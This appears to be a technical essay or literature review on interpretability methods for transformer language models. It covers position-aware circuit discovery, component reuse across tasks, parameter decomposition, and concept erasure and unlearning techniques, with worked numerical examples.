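Keeping positions separate produces enormous graphs. On IOI prompts, Haklay and colleagues count about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 Small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Patching each edge in its own run would take far too long, so they estimate the effects instead. Their starting point is edge attribution patching, a method by Syed and colleagues:

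change in M ≈ (z* − z) · ∇M

M is the score of interest, such as the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name. The sending component's output is z on the original prompt and z* on an altered prompt. The gradient ∇M gives the slope of the score with respect to each number in the receiving component's input. If the patch would raise one of those numbers by 3 and the slope there is −0.5, the estimated change in the score is −1.5. A single backward pass computes the slopes for all components, so the researcher doesn't need a new run for every edge.

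This formula covers only edges between components at the same position. Haklay and colleagues' extension, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), adds three edges for each pair of positions that a head connects. Consider a head at the last token of a prompt that draws on "Bob":

- The value edge replaces the value vector at "Bob". The head attends to the same places as before but picks up different content.
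- The key edge replaces the key vector at "Bob". This changes how strongly the head attends to "Bob" and, because the attention weights must sum to one, how strongly it attends to everything else.
- The query edge replaces the last token's query vector, but only where the head compares it with the key at "Bob".

In each case PEAP recomputes the head's output exactly, including the new attention weights. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient, so it approximates only the effect of that change on the rest of the network. The three scores help distinguish a head that attends to the wrong position from one that retrieves the wrong content, which ablating the head's whole output at that position can't do.

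Haklay and colleagues build a circuit from the scores by starting at the model's output at the last position and working backwards. At each step they consider the edges that lead into components already in the circuit and add the one with the largest absolute score. When the circuit reaches the desired size, they delete any part that has no path back to the input.

A position-by-position search sometimes finds that a head has mostly one role. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines how the language model pythia-1b passes on whether a subject is singular or plural. Each intervention targeted only the attention between one source position and the position where the model makes its prediction. Some heads in layer 15 carried information to the prediction almost entirely from the subject, and none of the heads tested drew on either occurrence of "the". For a head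 that relies almost entirely on the subject, ablating it everywhere should have nearly the same effect on this task as ablating only its link to the subject. The sentences tested all followed one fixed pattern, so the same heads may well do other things in other text.

### Where the linear estimate fails

The gradient measures the slope of the score at the model's normal activations. Multiplying it by the full change assumes that the slope stays the same up to the patched value. For example, if the score rises from 0 to 4 as an activation a goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 4, the slope is zero at the normal value of a = 2. The estimated effect of setting a to zero is therefore zero, but the score actually drops by 4.

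The estimates are also additive, meaning that the estimated effect of patching two edges together is the sum of their separate estimates, so the estimated interaction is always zero. Simple formulas for the three heads from the start of this section show the consequence. Let a₁ and a₂ be a head's contributions at the two positions, each equal to 1 normally and 0 when ablated.

| Head | Score | Estimated single drops | Estimated joint drop | True joint drop |
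|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | 4 · min(1, a₁ + a₂) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Two necessary steps | 4 · a₁ · a₂ | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Opposed contributions | 5a₁ − 4a₂ | 5 and −4 | 1 | 1 |

The estimated single drops are correct for all three heads, but the estimated joint drop is correct only where the contributions add. PEAP therefore solves the problem that pooling causes with opposed contributions, but not that of redundant copies. Both copies get a score of zero, so a search that adds the highest-scoring edges first will skip them.

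*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) similarly argues that scoring edges separately ignores how they interact, and that the linear approximation is fast but likely to lead to suboptimal circuits. In support of the approximation, Haklay and colleagues cite Syed and colleagues' finding that edge attribution patching outperformed a greedy search that used real patches. A greedy search that tests one edge at a time also has trouble with interactions, so exact measurements of single edges don't guarantee a better circuit.

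Haklay and colleagues do use real ablations when they test the finished circuit. If the search has left out both redundant copies, ablating everything outside the circuit removes them together and faithfulness falls. The drop would show that the circuit is incomplete, but it wouldn't identify what is missing.

### Matching positions across prompts

A single prompt is rarely enough to establish a circuit, so researchers average scores over hundreds of prompts. To do this, they must decide which positions correspond across prompts. Every version of the prompt about a war that lasted from 1741 to some later year has the same number of tokens, so the fifth token in one version can be matched with the fifth in another. But if one prompt has "war" where another has "Black Plague", all the later tokens shift position.

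Earlier work mostly avoided this difficulty. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues chose five important single-token roles by hand, including the first and second mention of the repeated name. According to Haklay and colleagues, the automatic methods that could account for position had been tried only in narrow or highly templated settings.

Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that divides every prompt in a dataset into the same parts in the same order. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" both fall into a span called "subject". For each pair of spans, the method adds up the scores of the edges connecting them, then averages over the prompts. To test the resulting circuit on a prompt, it translates each edge between spans back into the edges between that prompt's tokens.

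They wrote some schemas by hand and had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write others from examples. In one variant, Claude also received a mask marking the tokens that most influenced the model under study, with influence again estimated from gradients. Claude then divided each prompt according to the schema. The main results used the best of three attempts. In those runs, 92% to 100% of the divisions were valid, meaning they covered every token with the right spans in the right order, and people agreed with 81.5% to 100% of the labels, depending on the task and method. In one of the weaker attempts, only 48.1% of the divisions were valid.

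Schemas let PEAP find circuits in less uniform text, but they bring back some of the pooling that PEAP was meant to avoid. The method adds signed scores within a span, so it can still miss an edge that helps at "Black" and hurts at "Plague", because the scores cancel. A schema also fixes the order of its spans. This is a problem for IOI prompts, because the name that the model should give may come before or after the other name in the opening clause. Haklay and colleagues treated the two orders as separate datasets. A single schema could cover both only by putting the two names in one span, which would mix the signals from names that the model must tell apart.

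### Smaller circuits, with an exception

Haklay and colleagues compared circuits that distinguish between positions with circuits that don't. They used IOI, the years task, and Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. Their main measure was hard faithfulness, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model.

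On all three tasks, circuits that distinguish positions reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that don't. On the year task in GPT-2 Small, the difference was several orders of magnitude. Part of this is automatic, since a circuit that doesn't distinguish positions also includes each useful edge at positions where it isn't used. But the smaller circuits still gave the model's answers after all the other edges were ablated, which shows that those unused edges were dispensable.

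Schemas that Claude wrote with the help of the mask produced circuits about as faithful as those from human schemas. Without the mask, the results were usually worse. On the year task, the human schema and the one Claude wrote with the mask separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, which the answer has to exceed. The schema Claude wrote without the mask put all four digits into one span. Its small circuits were less faithful than those from the divided schemas, but its larger circuits were more faithful.

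Haklay and colleagues selected Winobias prompts on which Llama-3-8B gives the stereotyped, wrong answer. Small circuits often gave the correct answer on these prompts, and the model's bias returned only as the circuits grew. This effect was particularly strong in circuits that distinguish positions. They suggest that some components promote both answers at once, but they didn't examine individual components. If they are right, separating positions isn't enough to separate a component's roles here, because the same component at the same position contributes to both the right answer and the biased one.

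### When no single position restores the answer

TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that predicts the labels of test rows in a table from other rows whose labels are known. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave it tables in which the label is y = a · b + c. They corrupted the input, restored the clean activation at one position at a time, and measured how much of the original prediction came back.

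With one test row, the sequence had 265 positions. Restoring the last position, which belongs to the test row's label, recovered 100% of the prediction, and restoring any other had at most a negligible effect. With 64 test rows, the sequence had 328 positions. Restoring any one of them recovered little of the prediction, and the most effective position was not the last. Gupta and colleagues conclude that when the score averages over many test rows, no single position carries enough of the computation for the method to locate it.

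Averaging across predictions is a less interesting possible explanation for the null result. The sequence grows by exactly one position for each test row, so each test row probably has its own position. If each of the 64 predictions depends on its own position, restoring one position repairs one prediction and recovers only about 1/64 of the average, or 1.6%. The experiment would then find almost nothing even if each computation were perfectly localized. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the averaged clean and corrupted predictions were too close to calculate a valid recovery for any position, so the null result is weak evidence in any case.

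Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They restored the block of activations that holds the label in all 512 samples of the same task at once. At the last layer, this recovered about 100% of the prediction. A large batch therefore doesn't prevent recovery as long as the patch covers every row that the score depends on.

A different task gave a more convincing example of work spread over many positions. The label was the square of the sum of 50 columns, and Gupta and colleagues restored one block of columns at a time. No block recovered a noticeable share of the prediction at any layer. They attribute this to the model needing all 50 columns to compute the sum before squaring it. Adding more rows to the table doesn't create this dependence across columns, and restoring blocks one by one doesn't separate the columns' roles.

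### What a score at each position leaves open

A score measures how much a head's work at a position affects the answer, but not what that work is. A head that scores 2 at both "Alice" and "Bob" might fetch a country at both names, or it might fetch a country at one and register the order of the names at the other. Unequal scores are just as ambiguous, because a head can perform the same operation at both names and score 5 at "Alice" and 0 at "Bob" if the question is only about Alice.

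Testing for a shared function requires a different experiment, such as moving the head's activation from one position to the other and checking whether later layers use it in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that differences between circuits are not evidence of different mechanisms until researchers have tried each circuit under the other's conditions.

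The researcher, or the language model that writes the schema, must also choose which positions count as equivalent. Haklay and colleagues note that no gold standard for schemas exists. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how the language model Gemma-2 2B learns from examples in its prompt, treats each example's input as one position and its output as another, even where they span several tokens. This is a natural choice for studying how information moves between examples, but it would hide differences in role among the tokens of a single input.

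For Alice and Bob, any choice of spans affects the result. Feng and Steinhardt found information about each person both at the name and at the token after it. If a schema separates these two tokens, it may count one role as two, and both tokens may score zero if they hold redundant copies. Joining them adds their effects together, which hides any difference between them. The gradient mask doesn't solve this problem, because it may also assign little influence to a token whose information is available elsewhere. To choose the right spans, a researcher would already have to know which tokens the model treats as belonging to the same person.

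## Can a component shared by several tasks be divided into parts with one job each?

Scoring a head at each position doesn't separate its roles when two tasks need it at the same position. The head may be doing one general job that both tasks rely on, or two jobs with different parts of its weights. It can be divided into parts with one job each only in the second case.

### Heads that work for two tasks

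Early circuit studies examined one task at a time, and critics objected that this revealed little about the model as a whole. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick responded in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) by comparing IOI with another task, Colored Objects, in GPT2-Medium. A Colored Objects prompt lists three things, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

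They used path patching to rank the attention heads for each task and kept the top 2% at each stage of the search. The two circuits together contained 32 different heads, 25 of which (78%) belonged to both. Some of the shared heads detect a repetition, either of a name or of the object in the question. Others are the name movers, or mover heads, which copy a name in one task and a colour in the other.

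The tasks differ in how the repetition steers the mover heads. In IOI, three "inhibition heads" steer them away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherer heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what picking one of the three colours at random would give. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers had no effect.

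The inhibition heads are also active on Colored Objects, but they suppress the right colour along with the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four middle-layer heads to make the circuit behave as it does on IOI, accuracy on Colored Objects rose to 93.7%.

On this evidence, a mover head has one job, copying, which both tasks require. It probably can't be split into a part for names and a part for colours, and ablating it would harm performance on both tasks. But Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks that they expected to require similar steps, so the 78% doesn't show how much unrelated tasks share.

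### Ablating another task's circuit

A large overlap between two tasks' circuits can mean that the tasks use the same algorithm, or only that the model needs the shared components for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tried to distinguish the two by ablating each task's circuit and measuring the damage to other tasks. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard versions of ARC, a set of school science questions. The main experiments covered five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

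For each task, they scored every component on 1,000 prompts and kept the top 10% for each prompt. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half of the prompts. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG is a form of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the altered and the original input, so it depends less on the slope at a single point. RelP replaces the gradient with a relevance signal that it passes back from layer to layer. They built circuits both from whole attention heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) and from individual MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

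Deleting a tenth of a network is likely to hurt it whichever tenth one picks. To allow for this, Li and Subramani also ablated a control set, drawn at random from outside the circuit and matched to it in the number of components of each type:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If a model normally scores 80%, but 60% without a random control set from outside the circuit and 20% without the circuit, necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5. The control accounts for the damage from having a smaller network, but not for the loss of parts that every task needs, because removing the control set leaves those parts in place. A circuit can therefore pass this test without containing anything specific to its task. Most circuits passed, although the one for Boolean logic scored low at both scales.

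An exact match is also difficult in the Gemma models, where MLP blocks make up more than 93% of an average EAP-IG circuit. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit that includes about 20 leaves too few for a matching control set.

Li and Subramani tested for specificity by measuring how much a task's accuracy dropped when they ablated its own circuit, then subtracting the average drop from ablating the other five circuits. They call this difference the specificity gap. They also measured consistency, the share of each prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers.

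| Scale and scoring method | Specificity gap (points) | Median consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

When circuits were made of whole components, ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task nearly as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits were much more specific on average, but they contained only a small part of what the model used on any one prompt. IOI was an exception to that average, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

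Two circuits that mostly overlap could still differ in a few decisive components. Li and Subramani therefore divided each pair of component-level circuits into a shared core and a set exclusive to each task, then ablated each part separately. They used only components that appeared on every prompt of a task. Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating a task's exclusive set generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as its own, but ablating addition's exclusive set removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

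In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani didn't analyse further. The other three were attention heads. One attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token. The other two attended to the relevant words in every task, so they look like general-purpose components of the kind Merullo and colleagues described.

The contrast between components and neurons may be partly due to the size of the ablations. Each prompt's neuron circuit contains 10% of the neurons, and the task's circuit typically covers about 4% of that, so it can contain at most about 0.8% of the model's neurons. Some component-level circuits contain most of the model's MLP blocks. If deleting those blocks ruins the model for every task, the specificity gap will be near zero regardless of what the blocks do. Li and Subramani mainly used zero ablation, which makes this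 more likely, though they report that their conclusions also held with mean ablation.

The scoring method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. For the same task, the component-level circuits from EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Finding a component in "the circuit for addition" is therefore weak evidence about its job.

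Neurons may also be the wrong unit, because networks can represent more features than they have neurons. They do this by spreading each feature over many neurons, an arrangement called superposition, so a single neuron contributes to several features. Li and Subramani also built circuits from features that a separate network had learned to extract from Gemma 2 2B. These circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

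### Splitting the weights

Heads and neurons are units of the architecture, and nothing in training requires each to have a single job. Parameter decomposition looks for better units in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

A subcomponent reads one direction of its input, V_c, and writes one direction of its output, U_c. For an input x, it adds (V_c · x)U_c to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate jobs that are in superposition.

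Training penalizes the squared difference between the original matrix and the sum of the subcomponents. This keeps the method from building a new network that gives the same answers in a different way. Many splits meet this requirement, because a matrix can be written as a sum of simple matrices in infinitely many ways, much as 10 is both 6 + 4 and 7 + 3. The method looks for a split in which the network needs as few subcomponents as possible to process each input.

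To do so, it needs to know which subcomponents an input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues define causal importance, g, as a number between 0 and 1. If g is 0, one can ablate the subcomponent by any amount without changing the output. If g is 1, one can't ablate it at all. Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so they train small auxiliary networks to predict it. They then multiply each subcomponent by a random mask:

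m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on. One with g = 0 gets a mask anywhere between 0 and 1, and one with g = 0.6 gets a mask between 0.6 and 1. The method trains the masked network to reproduce the original network's output, while a penalty on g drives as many subcomponents as possible towards zero. Without the penalty, the auxiliary networks could rate every subcomponent as important.

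The masks are random because switching off all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together can miss contributions that cancel. Suppose subcomponent A raises a score by 3 and B lowers it by 3. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so that test alone would support g = 0 for each. A random mask of 0.9 on A and 0.2 on B changes the score by 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1, which shows that A and B are not both unimportant.

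Redundant copies are a harder case because rating one copy as important and the other as unimportant passes the test for every possible mask, and so does the reverse. Either result would show one copy in use and the other idle, although the network treats them alike.

### Important at one word and not at another

A subcomponent runs at every position but may matter at only some. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) and found a subcomponent in an MLP layer that matters mainly at verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its causal importance is 1 at the first "like" and 0 at the second. Giving each word a single importance rating would get one of the two wrong, and so would using a fixed list of subcomponents for the whole sentence.

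In this case the subcomponent's activation alone would have distinguished the two, since it is much lower at the second "like". Activation isn't always enough, though. A query subcomponent in one attention layer responds strongly to most forms of "to be", but it usually matters after "it" or "there", as in "it was announced", and not after "he" or "she". A query affects attention only if an earlier position has a matching key, so its importance depends on words elsewhere in the text.

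In the 2025 method, the network that predicted a subcomponent's importance received only that subcomponent's own activation, so it couldn't have made this distinction. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced it with a transformer that takes in the model's activations from all layers and positions and assigns every subcomponent a separate importance at each position. The masks also differ by position, so the masked model effectively uses different weight matrices at different words. In principle, a researcher could switch off one part of a head at "Alice" and leave it on at "Bob".

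### A whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 mattered at any one position.

Random masks on thousands of subcomponents will almost never produce the most damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also adjusts masks by gradient ascent, within the range that the importance values allow, to push the output as far as it can from the original. It then trains the decomposition to keep the output close to the original under both these masks and random ones. They report that without this step, an adversary could find masks that made the output worse than random.

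They also added a penalty against subcomponents with several jobs, after finding some that took part in two unrelated computations. The penalty on importance doesn't discourage this, because one subcomponent that matters at 256 positions costs the same as two that matter at 128 positions each. The new penalty grows faster than the number of positions, s:

penalty = s · log₂(1 + s)

The penalty is now 256 × log₂ 257 ≈ 2,049 for the single subcomponent and 2 × 128 × log₂ 129 ≈ 1,795 for the two smaller ones together, so splitting the single subcomponent lowers the total.

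The resulting parts can span several attention heads. One head in the second attention layer directs about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so an ordinary analysis would label it a previous-token head. VPD traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each with weights in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

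The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. So the head takes part in at least two jobs, and each job involves several heads. The query subcomponent doesn't have a single job either, since it matters at 96.7% of tokens and only its pairing with a particular key has a specific role. VPD's procedure for grouping subcomponents into larger mechanisms would tend to miss such pairs, because it is limited to subcomponents that matter at the same position.

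VPD also found much larger circuits than a simple ablation did. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction when all the others are off, and found six. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

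The six subcomponents can produce the right word by themselves, but an adversary that could switch the others partly back on reduced that word's probability to less than 0.0005, because the six don't suppress the computations that favour other words. A set chosen to withstand the adversary needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability could fall to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the circuit literature has this problem, since researchers usually ablate everything outside a circuit in one fixed way. The problem would also help explain why the IOI circuit sometimes favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

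### How much the ablations can prove

This evidence is somewhat circular. Bushnaq and colleagues define an important subcomponent as one that they can't ablate, use ablations to train the decomposition, and then judge it largely by how well it withstands ablations, so success could simply mean that the training worked.

The decomposition can still fail this test, though, because a new adversary can try masks that never came up in training, and it does poorly when the adversary searches for longer. The KL divergence between the masked and original predictions, which is zero when the two are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore have a large effect on the predictions.

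The decomposition also loses accuracy even without an adversary. With only the important subcomponents on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues defend their criterion by arguing that it rules out a decomposition with one component for every text in the training data, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. Switching on the right component for each text would give perfect results but reveal nothing about how the network works. The criterion requires the results to hold with the other components on or off in any combination, and this lookup table fails because those components would interfere. The same requirement lets explanations of different inputs be combined, since the parts needed for one input can stay on without disturbing another.

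This is a good reason not to accept a set of parts just because it suffices by itself. It doesn't prove that parts that pass a stricter test are the network's real mechanisms, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

They don't want complete robustness either. When a network has more circuits than neurons, each idle circuit adds a little interference, which mostly cancels out. An adversary could delete all the negative interference and keep the positive, which would add up to a large error from circuits the network isn't using. To prevent this, they evaluate the decomposition with an adversary that must use the same masks for a whole batch of texts. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. Their working standard is that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people would realistically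 perform, on the inputs they care about.

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that ablating weights avoids the choice of a replacement activation. This is only partly true, because multiplying a subcomponent by zero removes its entire output, including any constant part. One subcomponent in the last attention layer seems to act as a fixed offset. Ablating it almost eliminated the model's ability to close an angle bracket, while ablating the other output subcomponents in that layer's part of the circuit lowered the probability of the right bracket only from 0.547 to 0.498. They think the offset keeps later activations at their usual size and does nothing specific to brackets. High causal importance therefore doesn't show that a subcomponent has a job in the task.

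### Evidence that doesn't rest on ablation alone

Toy models provide one independent check on the 2025 method, because researchers know in advance what mechanisms the models contain. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the method recovered those mechanisms in every toy model they tried.

For the language model, they checked whether the texts on which each subcomponent matters have something in common. They showed a second language model several texts on which a subcomponent matters and one on which it doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The second model did this about as well as it did for units from transcoders, a rival method that replaces MLP layers with wider, sparser ones, provided they ignored importance values below 0.1. Some subcomponents still respond to more than one topic. One of the six in the princess example responds to both women's names and scientific text.

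The number of subcomponents VPD used was also stable, at 6,500 to 7,000, when Bushnaq and colleagues gave it between half and four times as many as in the main experiment. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the units available to them. VPD's stable count suggests that the network, rather than the researcher's settings, determines the number of parts, although two decompositions could have the same number of parts and still contain different ones.

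We can learn more about a subcomponent's job from the kind of error its ablation causes than from the size of the loss. In the bracket example, ablating two MLP subcomponents together cut the probability of the closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions towards other closing symbols, so the model still predicted that something should be closed but not which symbol should close it.

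Editing is a more demanding test because it requires changing what a subcomponent does without affecting anything else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that matters at the first character of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but it also changed some predictions elsewhere.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the same weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, since the model has a few subcomponents that deal almost only with emoticons.

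None of these experiments repeats Li and Subramani's comparison between tasks. One could ablate the subcomponents that matter for closing brackets, measure how much performance on pronouns drops, and then do the reverse. If each ablation had little effect on the other task, that would be better evidence of separate jobs than robustness to the kind of masks used in training.

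## Does removing a feature remove only that feature?

A researcher who doesn't want to split the weights can instead delete a feature from the activations while the model runs. If the feature is a direction v of length 1 in the residual stream, the simplest deletion is a projection:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v measures how far the activation h extends along v. The formula subtracts exactly that much, so nothing remains along v.

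Removing one feature can also weaken others. Suppose the removed feature has the direction v = (1, 0) and a second feature has the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). An activation with 5 units of the second feature and none of the first is (3, 4). The projection turns it into (0, 4), and the reading along w falls from 5 to 3.2. The second feature loses 36% of its strength, which is (v·w)², even though the first feature was absent. Only features perpendicular to v avoid this loss, and a network in superposition has more features than perpendicular directions, so its features can't all be perpendicular to one another.

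A projection can also remove too little. If a model represents a noun's gender along several directions, deleting one of them leaves the others available to later layers.

### Erasing a concept for all linear classifiers

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes leftover directions by repeating the projection. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations, projects out the directions it uses, then does the same with what is left until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

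Removing a feature with iterative nullspace projection (INLP) can destroy a large part of the activation. Belrose and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove part of speech (18 categories, such as noun and verb) from the activations of the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), deleted 17 dimensions.

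The choice of method also changed which layers part of speech seemed to matter in. INLP did the most damage to BERT's predictions at layer 6, while LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11.

LEACE needs no repeated training, because a formula gives the answer directly:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation with each other, P keeps only the directions that vary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the two class averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ is invertible, the formula becomes

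r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

LEACE therefore moves each activation along the line that joins the two class averages, and the correlations between directions determine how far. If the activations have zero mean and their covariance matrix is the identity, this is the plain projection with v = δ/|δ|. *MidSteer* (2026) proves the same link for methods that steer a model by deleting a concept.

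After LEACE, every class has the same average activation. Belrose and colleagues prove that the class averages are equal exactly when no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation and always makes the same prediction. This holds for every convex loss, including the one normally used to train classifiers. Among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE makes the class averages equal with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

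### What equal averages leave behind

A network's nonlinear layers can recover a concept even when the class averages are equal. Suppose half the activations in class A are −1 and half are +1, while every activation in class B is 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but an MLP layer can still compute the absolute value with two neurons and separate the classes perfectly.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can help rank members of two classes when the classes have the same average score. For example, if class A has the values −3, 1, 1 and 1 and class B is always 0, both average 0, but a random member of A scores higher than a member of B three times out of four.

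The averages may also match overall but differ within subgroups. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations on short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. The difference between women and men in the same profession in the share of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the profession classifier on the erased activations raised this gap to 0.158. This may be because LEACE equalized the averages for women and men over all professions together, while the gap compares them within each profession.

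Positions can form subgroups in the same way. Suppose the activation along some direction is +1 for singular and −1 for plural at the subject of a sentence, and the reverse at the verb. If a researcher fits LEACE to both positions together, the singular and plural averages along that direction are already equal, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. A head that attends only to the subject can still recover grammatical number perfectly. Fitting LEACE separately at each position avoids this, but it requires labelled data for each position and a way to match positions across prompts. Even then, the guarantee covers each activation vector separately, not relations between two vectors.

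### Switching off a learned feature

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction dᵢ has a strength fᵢ(h), which is zero at most positions. To switch off feature i, the researcher subtracts its contribution:

h′ = h − fᵢ(h)dᵢ

Removing a feature with the autoencoder, unlike projecting out its direction, changes nothing where the feature is inactive. The invented numbers below show the difference. One position in ten has the feature, and the activation there has a component of 11 along the feature's direction. At the other positions, unrelated features produce a component of 1. The example assumes that the autoencoder attributes only the amount above 1 to the feature. For LEACE, it assumes that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

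| Method | Reading at a position with the feature | Reading at a position without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 |
| LEACE | 2 | 2 |
| Autoencoder feature switched off | 1 | 1 |

Projection is zero ablation restricted to one direction, and in this simple case LEACE is mean ablation. LEACE makes the positions indistinguishable partly by adding some of the feature to positions that lacked it.

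Researchers who want a model to forget something often clamp features to negative values instead of zero. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) did this to features that were often active on text about the unwanted subject and rarely active on text covering what the model should retain. The aim was to lower scores on WMDP-bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, and the study also measured side effects on general knowledge questions and ordinary web text.

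The method in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also measures the share of token positions where at least one selected feature is active, and clamps the features only if that share is high enough. Selecting 10 to 20 features lowered WMDP-bio scores with little damage to general knowledge. With 30 features and strong clamping, the model began to do worse on material it should have kept. With too few features, some texts about the unwanted subject didn't trigger the clamp.

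This condition helps decide whether a whole text is about biology, but it doesn't help separate Alice from Bob, because a feature active for both counts towards the same total.

### One position or all of them

Suppose a prompt says that Alice and Bob both live in France. Deleting the "France" feature at every position removes it for both. Deleting it only at "Bob" leaves Alice's intact, but it also leaves the copy that Feng and Steinhardt found at the token after a name, so the model may still correctly answer where Bob lives.

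All the methods above have this problem. A projection at one position removes one direction from one vector, LEACE's guarantee applies only to the vector it edits, and an autoencoder feature removed at one token can stay active at the next.

Deleting the feature at every position of one layer removes the direct copies, but later layers may rebuild it from nonlinear traces or correlated information. In Belrose and colleagues' BERT experiment, erasing part of speech at an early layer did little harm. They concluded that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. Early erasure may also do little harm because it leaves more layers to rebuild the information.

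To prevent such recovery, they developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. The order matters, because each edit changes what the later layers receive:

1. Fit LEACE to the activations at the first layer and apply it.
2. Run the next layer on the edited activations.
3. Fit a new LEACE to the result, and continue to the last layer.

Fitting all layers on the undisturbed model and applying the edits together could leave some of the concept behind.

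Scrubbing part of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. For Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57. A predictor that uses only the frequency of each token would have a loss of 2.66 on the same text. Missing information alone can't raise a model's loss above that level, so the scrubbing must also have disrupted how Pythia used the remaining information.

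Information can also persist in places the removal didn't target. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) argues that methods for erasing knowledge from a model's weights concentrate on MLP layers and overlook the token embeddings, where the residual stream starts. Knowledge left there could make an erased concept easier to relearn. Adding embedding edits to existing methods consistently improved erasure but slightly reduced coherence.

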